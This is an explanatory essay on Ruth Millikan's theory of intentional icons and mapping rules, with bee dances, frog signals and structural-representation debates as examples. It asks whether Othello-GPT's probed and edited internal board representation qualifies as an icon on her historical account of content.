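# Ruth Millikan's intentional icons and the question of world models in language models

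## What are intentional icons and mapping rules?

Philosophers use the word "intentionality" to mean aboutness. A belief that it will rain is about rain, a road map is about roads, and a burst of firing in a frog's optic nerve is, on some theories, about a passing fly. Fitting intentionality into the natural sciences requires explaining what makes one physical state about another, and also how a state can be wrong about its object, which has proved harder.

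If a mental state represented whatever caused it, it could never misrepresent anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and comes to believe that there is a cat nearby. If causes fix content, the fox is one of the things her belief represents, so the belief's content is "a cat or a small fox" and Joan has made no mistake.

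The American philosopher Ruth Millikan set out a different answer in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) and developed it in later books, including *Varieties of Meaning* (2004). She treats representations roughly as a biologist treats hearts and eyelids, as things that have a job and can fail at it. Millikan (1991), in *Compare and Contrast Dretske, Fodor, and Millikan on Teleosemantics*, insists that a theory must distinguish a false representation, which has failed at its job, from something like a pebble, which has no such job and represents nothing. She calls the basic kind of representation an *intentional icon*. The notion offers a test for the claim that a neural network such as Othello-GPT, which learned from records of moves in the board game Othello, contains a model of the board.

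### Proper functions and Normal explanations

An item's *proper function* is what it is for, which Millikan determines from the item's history. Hearts pump blood and also thump, but only the pumping helped the owners of past hearts survive. There are still hearts because of that pumping, so pumping, but not thumping, is a proper function of hearts. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, describes the function of a type as what it "has been doing to account for its continued reproduction".

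The *Introduction* to the collection *Millikan and Her Critics* (Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford 2013) quotes at length a fuller statement from 1989, which gives two ways an item can get a function. If the item is a copy of earlier items and exists because they did a certain thing, doing that thing is its *direct* proper function. If some older device made the item as a means to doing the device's own job, the item has a *derived* proper function. For example, the mechanism in a chameleon's skin has the direct function of matching the skin to the surface the animal sits on. The pattern it makes on one particular rock has the derived function of hiding the chameleon there, even if no chameleon ever had that pattern before.

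Many things besides genes are copied. Speakers repeat a word because of its past effects on hearers, and hearers keep responding in the usual way because doing so has been useful often enough, so words have proper functions too. Millikan also holds that learning and cultural transmission can confer functions.

An item's function does not depend on how often the item succeeds. The eyeblink reflex usually fires without keeping anything out of the eye, but keeping things out is still its function, because the rare successes explain why animals still have the reflex. Millikan calls an explanation of how an item did its job on past successful occasions a *Normal explanation*, with a capital N because it need not describe the average case. *Normal conditions* are the circumstances that a Normal explanation has to mention. For the eyeblink, one Normal condition is that something harmful is approaching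 the eye, although on most occasions nothing harmful is.

### The definition of an icon

An intentional icon stands between two mechanisms, a *producer* that makes it and a *consumer* (sometimes called an "interpreter") that uses it. Natural selection or learning has shaped the two to work together. They may be two animals, or two subsystems of one animal, such as a frog's visual system and the mechanism that shoots out its tongue. The two mechanisms don't have to be separate. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith raised the case of rats, whose internal maps may have no distinct map-reader. Millikan replied, as Ryder and colleagues report, that producers and consumers "can overlap in their components".

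In the 1984 book, the "real value" of a true icon is the condition in the world that it corresponds to. *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement* (Shea 2013) reproduces the three-condition definition for icons that represent how things are.

1. The real value must be "a Normal condition for performance of the icon's direct proper functions". To explain how such icons helped their consumers in the past, in other words, one has to mention that the corresponding condition held.
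2. There must be transformations of the icon that "correspond one-to-one" to transformations of the real value. A transformation here is any systematic change, such as turning the icon, lengthening it, or swapping one part for another. An icon therefore always belongs to a family of possible icons.
3. Each icon that results from such a change must have, as its own Normal condition, the correspondingly changed state of the world.

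The third condition connects the other two by requiring that when an icon works in the Normal way, it works because the corresponding condition in the world holds. Without this requirement, the family of icons might match a family of conditions in the world by luck, with no bearing on what the icons do. The *mapping rule* is the rule that pairs every possible icon in the family with its corresponding condition in the world.

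### The honeybee's dance

A honeybee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and other bees watch and then fly to the nectar. The angle between the dance and the vertical corresponds to the angle between the direction of the sun and that of the nectar, and the length of the waggling run corresponds to the distance. The dancing bee is the producer. The consumers are the mechanisms in the watching bees that turn the pattern of the dance into a direction of flight.

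Take a dance at 40 degrees from the vertical. The mapping rule pairs it with nectar 40 degrees from the sun's direction. Turn the dance another 10 degrees the same way and the result, a dance at 50 degrees, goes with nectar at 50 degrees. Shea has a compact formula for this. Let *I* be the mapping rule, *f* the operation of turning a dance by 10 degrees and *g* the operation of turning a direction in the field by 10 degrees. Then, for any dance *x*,

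*I*(*f*(*x*)) = *g*(*I*(*x*)).

Turning the dance and then applying the rule gives the same result as applying the rule and then turning the direction. For the 40-degree dance, both orders give 50 degrees.

Other rules satisfy the formula too. For example, a rule could add 90 degrees to each angle, pairing the 40-degree dance with nectar at 130 degrees and the 50-degree dance with nectar at 140. Such matches are easy to find, as Shea stresses, so there has to be a way to pick out the right one. In a passage from 1986, Millikan uses the bees' evolutionary history to do this. The right rule is the one by which dances had to map onto the world for the watching bees to reach nectar in the Normal way. Bees that flew 40 degrees from the sun after a 40-degree dance found nectar because it lay at 40 degrees, so the shifted rule doesn't explain their success.

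Now suppose a farmer mows the meadow while the forager is on its way home. The forager dances at 40 degrees, and the other bees fly out and find no nectar. The mapping rule has not changed, since it pairs types, namely possible dances and possible locations of nectar. But there is no *actual* mapping, meaning a correspondence between this dance and some particular nectar. The rule still gives the dance a content, and that content is false because no actual mapping holds. Shea points out that this is why the theory needs the rule to cover possible dances and locations. A rule that only paired actual dances with actual nectar would leave no room for error.

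It would also fail to account for new cases. Even if no bee happens to have danced at 84 degrees, such a dance would still map to nectar at 84 degrees, because the rule covers angles in general.

A sceptic may ask what justifies the general rule. The finite record of past dances fits equally well with a rule that gives 5 at 84 degrees and otherwise matches the usual one. Saul Kripke, drawing on Wittgenstein, raised this puzzle about addition. He defined "quus", an operation that matches "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise yields 5, and asked what makes it true that a person who has only added small numbers means plus rather than quus.

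Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, gives the example of a male hoverfly intercepting a passing female. He makes a turn equal to the angle of her image off the centre of his retina, minus a tenth of the image's angular velocity, plus or minus 180 degrees. If the image is 30 degrees off centre and moving at 200 degrees a second, he turns 30 − 20 + 180 = 190 degrees, which is the same as 170 degrees the other way. Millikan thinks the fly probably has no inner statement of this rule. But conforming to it is still one of the fly's biological purposes, because the mechanism that controls the turn spread partly by producing conformity to the rule and so bringing males and females together.

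The same reasoning applies to the bee. The explanation of how dances fed past colonies includes the plain rule of angles but not the odd exception at 84 degrees, which explains nothing. This assumes that one explanation of past success is better than its gerrymandered rivals. A determined sceptic could dispute that, but biologists make the same assumption whenever they assign a function.

### Splashes and shopping lists

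When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive for cover. The splash doesn't look like danger, but it is an icon because its time and place vary with the time and place of danger. A splash at the north end of the pond at dusk maps to danger at the north end at dusk, and changing the place or time of the splash changes the place or time of the danger it maps to. Millikan (2008), in *Some Different Ways to Think*, treats such cases as the lower limit of the notion and calls them "signals".

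The splash also shows how the mapping rule keeps irrelevant conditions out of the content. Fleeing beavers need oxygen, so oxygen is a Normal condition for a successful escape, just as danger is. But the splash is not about oxygen, because no variation in the splash corresponds to a variation in oxygen.

Most icons have far less structure than the English sentences used to report them. An English report of a bee dance has to mention the sun, the hive and the nectar, but no element of the dance stands for any of these separately. A bee cannot change the dance to be about water instead of nectar, or a landmark instead of the sun. The dance also has no negation, so a bee cannot signal that there is no nectar in a particular direction.

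Icons also differ in whether they state or direct. In an example Millikan borrows from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, a grocery list may serve as an inventory of what is in a bag or as a shopping list. When the list and the bag's contents don't match, the error is in the list if it is an inventory, but in the bag's contents if it is a shopping list. The proper function of a *goal icon*, which directs, is to guide its consumer to bring about the condition it maps to. A *fact icon*, which states, maps to a condition that must already hold for the consumer's way of using it to succeed. For example, a belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet can help keep the believer dry, in the Normal way, only if the umbrella is there.

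The bee's dance both states a fact and directs an action. A dance at 40 degrees maps to nectar in that direction and to a flight in that direction, which the dance has the function of causing. Millikan calls such double icons *pushmi-pullyu representations*, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. She regards them as more primitive than beliefs and desires, since an animal can act on one without first combining a fact with a goal by inference. Artiga objects in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that if simple representations have this double character, then the core claims of theories like Millikan's imply that every representation has it. That would be awkward for a theory on which human beliefs state facts without directing action.

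### What the frog's signal is about

A frog shoots out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. Its visual system produces a signal, which its prey-catching machinery consumes. The signal might be about a small, dark, moving thing, or a fly, or food. In the ponds where frogs evolved, a frog that snapped at one of these generally got all three, so critics conclude that a history of selection cannot settle the signal's content. That content determines whether the signal is false when the frog snaps at a lead pellet flicked past it.

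Millikan determines the signal's content by asking what its consumer needed. The consumer is the prey-catching machinery, whose job is to feed the frog. Any explanation of how it did so in the past has to mention that there was food where the tongue landed, but not that the food was small and dark, because those properties did not nourish the frog. Millikan writes that the mapped condition must fall under "a description under which it is causally possible for it to help account" for the consumer's success. The content is therefore something like "frog food, here, now", and the signal that the pellet sets off is false.

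What usually causes a signal may differ from what the signal is about. Male hoverflies, according to biologists Millikan cites, dart after pebbles, distant birds and tiny midges as well as the occasional female. The mechanism exists because of the females, but if typical causes fixed content, the male's signal would be largely about pebbles and birds, and he would almost never be in error. A true icon may even have the wrong sort of cause. Someone who infers from mistaken evidence that Daniel Dennett is in the next room may happen to be right, and the belief will then serve just as well as one based on good evidence.

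Millikan's theory has a counterintuitive consequence, which the philosopher Paul Pietroski illustrated with an invented species. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them an inner state that red things trigger. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb a hill each morning towards the red of the sunrise and thereby escape the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the absence of snorf, not red, even though a kimu might never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this result and answers that a representation need not represent the properties that cause it.

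A more technical worry is that the consumer's needs make the content too specific. A frog may die if it eats an infected fly, or if it eats while a crow stands nearby. Past success therefore also required uninfected flies and absent crows, so the content might have to be "uninfected food with no crow about". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan replies in *Varieties of Meaning* that the visual system would need the function of producing states that map onto so specific a condition. It could have that function only if something reaching the frog's eye carried information about infections and crows, and nothing does. This reply sensibly removes the extra conditions, but it relies on the producer to do so, and the encyclopedia leaves open whether this departs from her original view. Millikan rejects the reading on which the producer plays no part in fixing content,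 although many passages in her earlier writings suggest it.

Karen Neander, whose own theory starts from the producer, argues that the frog's signal represents small, dark, moving things, not food. The frog's eye responds to such things but is not sensitive to nutritional value, so she argues that evolution cannot have selected it for responding to nutrition. On her view, the signal is not in error when a pellet causes it, although a brain-damaged frog that snaps at its own limbs does misrepresent. Kingsbury, in *A Proper Understanding of Millikan*, maintains that the details of Millikan's theory, properly read, already answer the charge of indeterminacy. On food versus specks this seems right, because the theory does assign the signal a single content. It is less clear that this content is the right one for a science of vision, since Neander's suits an explanation of how the frog's visual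 system sorts what it sees, while Millikan's suits an explanation of why snapping keeps frogs alive.

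## Is a structural match enough for representation?

A street map matches a city in that points close together on the map correspond to places close together on the ground. On one view, this match is enough to make the map about the city, and the producers, consumers and histories in Millikan's theory are unnecessary. The philosopher Robert Cummins defended a view of this kind in a 1996 book. According to Millikan's *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, he holds that a representation represents everything whose structure it matches, and represents all of these things equally. Whether that could be right depends on how common such matches are.

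### How cheap a match is

In the simplest sense, an *isomorphism* pairs each item in one set with exactly one item in another, leaving no item in either set unpaired. In Shea's example, each parent brings one child to a music class, and pairing every child with his or her own parent is an isomorphism.

A *structure-preserving map* is a pairing that also carries relations or operations on one side over to relations or operations on the other. Suppose four children, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, sit in a circle, each beside a parent, *A*, *B*, *C* or *D*. Let *f* take each child to the next child on the left, let *g* take each parent to the next parent on the left, and let *I* take each child to his or her parent. The formula for the bee dance then holds here too:

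*I*(*f*(*x*)) = *g*(*I*(*x*)).

The child to the left of *a* is *b*, whose parent is *B*. Taking the steps in the opposite order, the parent of *a* is *A*, and the parent to the left of *A* is also *B*. If the parents swapped seats and the children did not, the equation would fail. While it holds, someone who can see only the children can work out how the parents are seated.

Nothing in the definition requires the pairing to follow parenthood, though. There are 24 ways of pairing four children with four adults (4 × 3 × 2 × 1), and every one of them is an isomorphism. Asking for structure as well doesn't narrow the field if any operation at all may count as structure. For example, pair *a* with *C*, *b* with *A*, *c* with *D* and *d* with *B*. The children's operation still runs from *a* to *b* to *c* to *d* and back to *a*. Following the new pairing gives an operation on the adults that runs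 from *C* to *A* to *D* to *B* and back to *C*. It has no simple connection with who sits where, but the equation holds perfectly. Shea gives the general recipe, in which *I*⁻¹ is the pairing run backwards:

*g*(*y*) = *I*(*f*(*I*⁻¹(*y*))).

We can construct a structural match between any two sets of equal size. Shea (2018) remarks in *Representation in Cognitive Science* that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already match the settlements, mountains and rivers of India under certain mappings. Even so, nobody could use the pebbles to navigate India.

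Peter Godfrey-Smith stated the resulting objection in *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature* (1996). If every group of internal states is isomorphic to every equally large group of conditions in the world, then isomorphism can't be what makes the states about one group of conditions rather than another.

Millikan raises much the same difficulty against Cummins. He makes room for error by giving each use of a representation a *target*, the thing it is supposed to match. In his main example, a chess program builds an internal structure whose target is the current position on the board, and there is an error if the structure doesn't match that position. Millikan answers that this doesn't settle whether a representation is correct unless something also determines which parts of the structure count, which relations among them count, and how to read them. The same structure matches any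 chess position under some reading or other. On her own theory, the right reading is the one that natural selection or learning designed the consumer to apply. Cummins leaves out the consumer's reading, so on his view a representation could be correct even if using it made the system break down.

### What is left for the mapping to do

Some of Millikan's statements suggest that her own theory rests on bare isomorphism, which would be odd given this criticism of Cummins. In *Varieties of Meaning* she writes that theories of content based on functions explain only how representations can be false. She calls them "piggyback theories" because they don't explain what aboutness is and so need a more basic theory, perhaps a causal theory or a picture theory. Her own more basic theory is that true representations map onto the world.

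Shea argues that this reverses the order of explanation. The natural relation between the angles of dances and the directions of nectar explains the success of past bees, and the history of selection singles out that relation. An isomorphism then follows automatically, since any theory that assigns a different condition to each dance pairs dances with conditions. Shea means this as a friendly correction. If selection alone fixes content, and the mapping is only a result, then the ease of finding mappings is no objection to Millikan.

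Shea imagines two codes in which the number of waggles in a bee's dance gives the distance to nectar, to show how little the shape of the mapping matters. He made up the figures for illustration.

| Waggles | Regular code | Scrambled code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 m | 75 m |
| 2 | 150 m | 300 m |
| 3 | 100 m | 60 m |
| 4 | 75 m | 150 m |
| 5 | 60 m | 100 m |

In the regular code, the distance is 300 metres divided by the number of waggles. The scrambled code has the same five distances in a haphazard order, but a history of selection could give it content just as well. Suppose that watching bees always flew 60 metres after three waggles, and that foragers performed three waggles often enough when there was nectar 60 metres away. The nectar at 60 metres would then explain why this behaviour fed the colony, so three waggles would mean nectar at 60 metres. The scrambled code also satisfies the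 formula, because adding a waggle corresponds to an operation that takes 75 metres to 300, 300 to 60, 60 to 150, and 150 to 100. Millikan accepts such cases in *Varieties of Meaning*, where she allows isomorphisms "as bizarre, as gruelike, as you please", an allusion to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's artificial colour term "grue".

The two codes differ when a bee performs six waggles for the first time. Under the regular code, six waggles mean nectar at 50 metres. A single mechanism may convert waggles into distances, and if selection favoured it for producing the general relation, a new dance gets its function from that relation. The scrambled code is just a list of five responses, none of which applies to six waggles. It still allows some novelty, because three waggles in a direction that no bee has danced before would mean 60 metres in that direction.

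A regular code also limits the effect of small mistakes. A bee that mistakes three waggles for two will fly 50 metres too far under the regular code but 240 metres too far under the scrambled one.

Millikan replied to Shea in *Millikan and Her Critics*. According to Ryder and colleagues, who edited the volume, she generally accepts his main point and says that by "isomorphism" she meant a correspondence between natural relations. But she does not accept that arbitrary codes are unproductive. She distinguishes "projectable" correspondences, which Shea would call non-arbitrary, from "substitutional" ones, which he would call arbitrary, and argues that both kinds are natural isomorphisms and yield productivity. The scrambled table still has no entry for six waggles, whether or not her distinction holds.

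Shea and Millikan also disagree about what the watching bees use. Shea thinks they rely only on the correlation between each type of dance and nectar at a certain place, so a scrambled code would serve them equally well if it were as reliable. Millikan objects that he is considering the producer's job and not the consumer's. A dance that is true by accident, like the lucky belief about Dennett, serves its consumers as well as any other, so correlation can't explain their success. She seems right about the accidental dance. But a bee that profits from one still doesn't need to compare it with any other dance, so her objection doesn't refute Shea's claim that the bees don't use the similarities among dances.

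If the bare mapping explains so little, much depends on what counts as explaining past success. Millikan's *A Bet With Peacocke* (1995) sets strict conditions for this. The same explanation must cover most past successes. Some bees may have reached nectar because it lay somewhere along their route, or because a strong wind blew them off course and onto it, but these lucky finds don't affect what a dance means. The producer must also have had a systematic way of making dances vary with the location of nectar, at least under some conditions, and the consumer must have had a systematic way of using that variation.

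Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, explain that this makes the mapping different in kind from a natural correlation. The number of rings in a trunk correlates with the age of the tree, but trees do not grow rings for anyone to read. A person can misread the rings, but the rings themselves can't be false. A dance can be false because dancers and watchers evolved together and there is a way the dance is supposed to correspond to the world.

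The philosopher Michael Rescorla doubts that even a structural match that guides behaviour is enough for representation. He thinks such a match need not give a bee's dance truth conditions. Millikan replies that Rescorla never says what more a truth condition would require, and Mann and Pain endorse her reply.

### Maps whose inner relations are put to use

Another response to the fact that isomorphisms are easy to find is to keep structure at the centre of the theory but count only the matches that a system uses. A worry about detectors partly motivates this response. On the views that Artiga (2026) calls liberal, a mechanism that responds to one specific stimulus and causes one particular effect can be a genuine representation. Critics reply that such a mechanism is merely a link in a causal chain. Many defenders of representation, including Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie, have therefore turned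 to internal models. O'Brien and Opie hold that internal items represent things by structural resemblance, which means that relations among the items mirror relations among the things. The items needn't look like what they represent.

The standard example is the *place cells* in the rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in navigation. Each place cell fires when the rat is in a particular location. Shea points out that this alone doesn't amount to a map. The cells aren't arranged in the brain the way the places are arranged in space, and a rat could use the cell for the top right corner just as a cue to pull a lever there. But cells for nearby places also tend to activate one another. When the rat is resting or asleep, place cells fire in sequences that correspond to routes it has taken before. They also fire in sequences for a route it is about to take, often one that leads to food.

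Current evidence suggests that rats use this activity to plan. Shea supposes, for simplicity, that a rat activates several sequences of cells leading to food and picks the shortest. If so, the rat uses co-activation, the tendency of one cell to activate another, as a stand-in for how close places are to each other.

Shea's definition of a structural correspondence generalises from the rat. Let *V* be a relation among internal items, such as co-activation, and *H* a relation among things in the world, such as nearness. There is a structural correspondence if some mapping *I* is such that, for any two items,

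*V*(*v*₁, *v*₂) ↔ *H*(*I*(*v*₁), *I*(*v*₂)).

In words, the first relation holds between two items exactly when the second holds between the things they map to. Real correspondences are only approximate, which Shea allows for. Such correspondences are still easy to find. But for one to be *exploitable*, later processing must be systematically sensitive to *V*, and *H* must matter to the tasks that the system has the function of performing. The system actually exploits the correspondence if the correspondence directly helps to explain how the system performs those tasks. Iwan Williams has since applied this idea of exploitation to language models.

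The added conditions exclude many structural matches. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, so the three calls can be ordered to match the heights of the predators. But the monkeys use only the correlation between each call and its predator. A vervet that hears the eagle call does not compare it with the other two, so the ordering plays no part in what it does.

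More surprisingly, the bee dance also fails to qualify as a structural representation in Shea's sense, which requires parts that the system uses together on a single occasion. Watching bees respond to one dance and do not compute with relations between dances. Shea still holds that the dance represents the location of nectar, but through correlation rather than structure. Millikan draws a related contrast in her review of Cummins. The interesting structure of a good map of Chicago is within the map itself, while that of the bee dance is in the relations among all the dances a bee could perform. Millikan's mapping rules need only the second kind of structure.

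Cummins describes a driverless car that steers by means of a pin running along a slot in a card. The bends in the slot match the bends in the track. As the wheels turn, they move the card along, so the pin reaches each bend in the slot when the car reaches the corresponding bend in the track. Shea adds that the car's function is to reach the end of the track. On that assumption, he counts the car as exploiting the match, because it uses distances on the card to keep track of distances on the ground. If the car instead detected its location at every moment and set the pin accordingly, the same card would no longer be an exploited map.

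Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, give a causal account of what it means to exploit a match. Structural similarity is causally relevant to success at a task if changing the degree of similarity would change the degree of success. A rat's ability to find food in a maze without landmarks should therefore improve or worsen with the match between its hippocampal map and the maze. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski expect this to hold only up to a point, because a map that reproduced every detail would be slow to use, and a model that fitted past data too closely would predict badly.

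### Tests for a proposed internal map

Shea, like Millikan, appeals to history. In his account, what counts as a task often depends on natural selection, learning, or whether performing it has helped the organism to persist. But he and the other structural theorists also require that relations among the internal items contribute to how the task is performed. Millikan has no such requirement, and a consumer that reacts to one icon at a time can meet her conditions.

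Shea could also accept some cases that Millikan, at least at first, could not. Neural activity sometimes settles spontaneously into a repeating cycle. Shea imagines a ten-stage cycle that happens to match ten stages in a plant's life. If an animal began to use the cycle's timing to work out the timing of the plant's growth, Shea would count the lucky match as exploited. Millikan requires a producer whose function is to make items that map onto the world by the consumer's rule, and nothing produced this cycle for that purpose.

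Suppose researchers find states inside an animal or a machine that line up with the rooms of a building. If bare isomorphism were enough for representation, they could have concluded that the system represents the rooms without examining it, because any system with enough distinct states can be mapped onto the rooms in some way.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's test varies the match and checks whether success at navigating varies with it. Shea also requires evidence that later processing responds to relations among the states, for instance by comparing routes, rather than just looking up a response to each state separately. To decide which of several correspondences matters, he suggests asking which one would most improve the system's chances of success if it were more accurate. He applies this to an experiment by Constantinescu and colleagues (2016), in which people learned to reshape cartoon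 birds that varied in neck length and leg length. Distances between patterns of brain activity corresponded to differences in both lengths together. A closer match to leg length alone would have helped people less than a closer match to both, and a closer match to the overall size of the image would hardly have helped at all.

To apply Millikan's test, the researchers would first have to identify the producer and the consumer of the states. They would then have to show that past consumers mostly succeeded because the states corresponded to rooms by one definite rule, and that this success explains why the system now has mechanisms that make and use such states. Altering the states can't establish this by itself, because it shows what the system does with them now, not how they came to be there. It can still provide evidence, because if a consumer goes wrong in just the way the rule predicts,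 its earlier successes probably depended on the same rule.

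## Does Othello-GPT's internal board count as an intentional icon?

Othello-GPT is easier to test in this way than an animal, because researchers can compute every board it ought to track, inspect all its training data, and rewrite its internal states. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT to continue lists of Othello moves without giving it the rules or showing it a board.

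### Reading and editing the board

The network is a small transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. Its vocabulary has 60 "words", one for each square where a player can place a disc (the four central squares start full). For each move in the sequence, the network has a list of 512 numbers, called activations, which its eight layers update in turn. A final step converts the activations into a probability for each possible next move.

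Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% before training. They also trained a network on data that left out every game beginning with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of the game tree. Its error rate was only 0.02%, so it had not simply memorised games.

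They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, were wrong about as few as 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% when the same kind of probe read an untrained network. Linear probes, which only weight and add the activations, were always wrong about at least 20%. This left open the possibility, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises, that the nonlinear probe computed the board and the network did not.

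In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely removed this doubt by labelling each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white. With the new labels, linear probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% with the old ones. The network's code for a black disc therefore switches between "mine" and "yours" with every turn.

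A probe can find information that the network never uses, so both teams also edited the activations. The opening position illustrates what an edit should do, using only the rules of Othello and not a run of the network. White holds d4 and e5, Black holds d5 and e4, and Black may play d3, c4, e6 or f5. If an edit makes the internal board wrongly mark d4 as Black's, White's only remaining disc on that board is e5, which Black can trap from e6 (against e4), f5 (against d5) or f6 (against d4). A network that uses its internal board should then drop d3 and c4 from its predicted moves and add f6.

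Li and colleagues adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output matched the altered board. Nanda and colleagues instead added the vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at each layer. Both teams took the network's top N predictions, where N was the number of legal moves on the altered board. They then added the number of illegal moves among those predictions to the number of legal moves missing from them.

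| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, reachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Flip a disc, unreachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc by adding a vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc by adding a vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The result does not seem limited to one network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the same games, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. With the full synthetic data, fewer than 0.1% of single predicted moves were illegal, though the rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% when the models predicted two moves in a row. They also looked for a linear transformation that would map one model's activations onto another's. The transformed activations matched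 closely, and they report up to 99% accuracy even without information about which activations belonged together.

Yuan and Søgaard consider this stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes, but for Millikan's purposes it is weaker evidence than the edits. Models trained on the same games could share a code for the moves played as easily as a code for the board, and aligning two models' codes does not show how either model uses its own.

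### Producer, consumer and mapping rule

The experimenters do not discuss Millikan, so fitting her terms to parts of the network is an interpretation of their results. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) describe layers 0 to 4 as building the board and layers 5 and 6 as computing which moves are legal. A natural interpretation is that the early layers are the producer and the later ones the consumer.

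Singh and colleagues studied 2,048 neurons in layer 5 and found that, for 913 of them, a short set of rules about the board predicts the neuron's activity well. A typical rule picks out a line of three squares in which the first is empty, the second holds an opposing disc and the third holds one of the player's own. They then silenced the neurons for one such pattern. For moves outside the central 16 squares, this cut the probability of the move the pattern makes legal to under 1% of its former value in 7.7% of cases. When a different pattern made the same move legal, a drop this large occurred in 0.76% of cases. The effect is specific to the pattern but far from total, and they infer that other mechanisms also contribute.

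*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) objects that theories like Millikan's take organised downstream use for granted. The objection may be fair when the question is how representation first arose in nature, but it matters less for Othello-GPT, because training built the later layers from random weights and researchers can check what those layers use.

The division between producer and consumer is not clean, however. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move, the network often identifies the legal moves in an earlier layer than it completes a correct board. They suggest that shortcuts work late in the game, when there are few empty squares and each is more likely to be a legal move. Edits to the board still controlled late predictions, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network seems to use both the board and the shortcuts. Millikan lets producers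 and consumers share parts, so the overlap doesn't stop the board from counting as an icon. But the board has no consumer when a shortcut alone produces the prediction.

The mapping rule pairs each possible setting of the square codes with an arrangement of discs, relative to the player about to move. Adding the "mine" vector for d4 corresponds to changing the disc on d4 to the current player's colour, much as rotating a bee's dance corresponds to rotating a direction in the field. Edits therefore make the systematic changes that Millikan's definition requires. They work even for boards that no legal game could reach, such as the altered opening position. The rule covers these boards although none occurred in training, just as the rule for bee dances covers a dance at 84 degrees even if no bee has ever danced at that angle.

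The mapping rule relates the network's internal board to an abstract game state, determined by the rules of Othello and the list of moves. Nobody played the synthetic games, and there was no physical board. This is a little awkward because Millikan requires the mapped condition to be able to play a causal part in explaining the consumer's success. A possible answer is that the program that generated the games had to keep track of the discs, in some form, to choose only legal moves, and this physical process shaped the lists from which the network learned.

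### Gradient descent as selection

In training, the network receives a penalty of −ln *p* for each prediction, where *p* is the probability it gave to the actual next move. *Gradient descent* then adjusts each of the network's weights slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty.

If the network had to predict the first move from the opening position, the best possible prediction would give each of the four legal moves a probability of 1/4, because by symmetry each starts a quarter of the random games. The penalty would be ln 4, or about 1.4. If the internal state wrongly marked d4 as Black's, most of the probability would go to e6, f5 and f6, leaving very little for d3 and c4, which start half of the games. If d3 and c4 each got a probability of one in a thousand, the penalty for each of those games would be about 6.9. Gradient descent would therefore change the weights that produced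 the wrong board.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares training to natural selection and derives the function of a configuration of weights from its role in reducing the training penalty. It also notes that mutations are random, while gradient descent adjusts weights in the direction of improvement. This difference shouldn't be a problem for Millikan's account, because an item's function depends on why it is still there, however the variants arose.

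Copying is a harder problem because Millikan's direct proper functions belong to copied items. Successful organisms leave offspring, but training alters a single network. One could reply that useful weights persist from one update to the next because changing them would have raised the penalty. Millikan accepts that learning confers functions, and a habit that an animal keeps because it brings rewards leaves no offspring either. On this reading, training gives the early layers the function of producing states that match the board. A state for a new board position then has a derived function, like the pattern on the chameleon's skin.

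Millikan's theory allows content to depend on learning as well as evolution, which partly protects it from one objection. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that a theory basing content solely on evolutionary history will be hard to apply to language models.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) give the fullest argument that pre-training can confer such functions. They distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from ultimate functions it serves by doing so. Descriptions usually far outnumber the states of the world they describe, so it takes fewer parameters to track the underlying state and predict from it than to memorise the descriptions. Training therefore favours internal states that track the world. In Othello, different orders of play can lead to the same board, so one internal board can serve for many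 lists of moves.

They conclude that Othello-GPT's square codes emerged because they enabled accurate predictions, and so acquired the function of carrying information about the board. A code is then correct or incorrect according to the state of the game, not just the text. They limit the argument to narrow domains, and note that games are unusually favourable cases because their rules are explicit and define success exactly.

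The argument from efficiency makes this history plausible but doesn't establish it. The experiments examine the finished network, whereas Millikan's theory concerns what explained success during training. Testing saved copies of the network from different stages of training would provide better evidence, especially if edits to the internal board began to control predictions as those predictions improved.

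Coelho Mollo and Millière also consider a more extreme case, in which an untrained language model has, by coincidence, exactly the weights of a trained one. They hold that its states would represent nothing, because it has no history of selection or learning to separate its successes from its failures. By the same reasoning, a chance duplicate of Othello-GPT would give the same results as the original in every probing and editing experiment, but its states would not represent a board. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to reject all historical theories of representation, including Millikan's.

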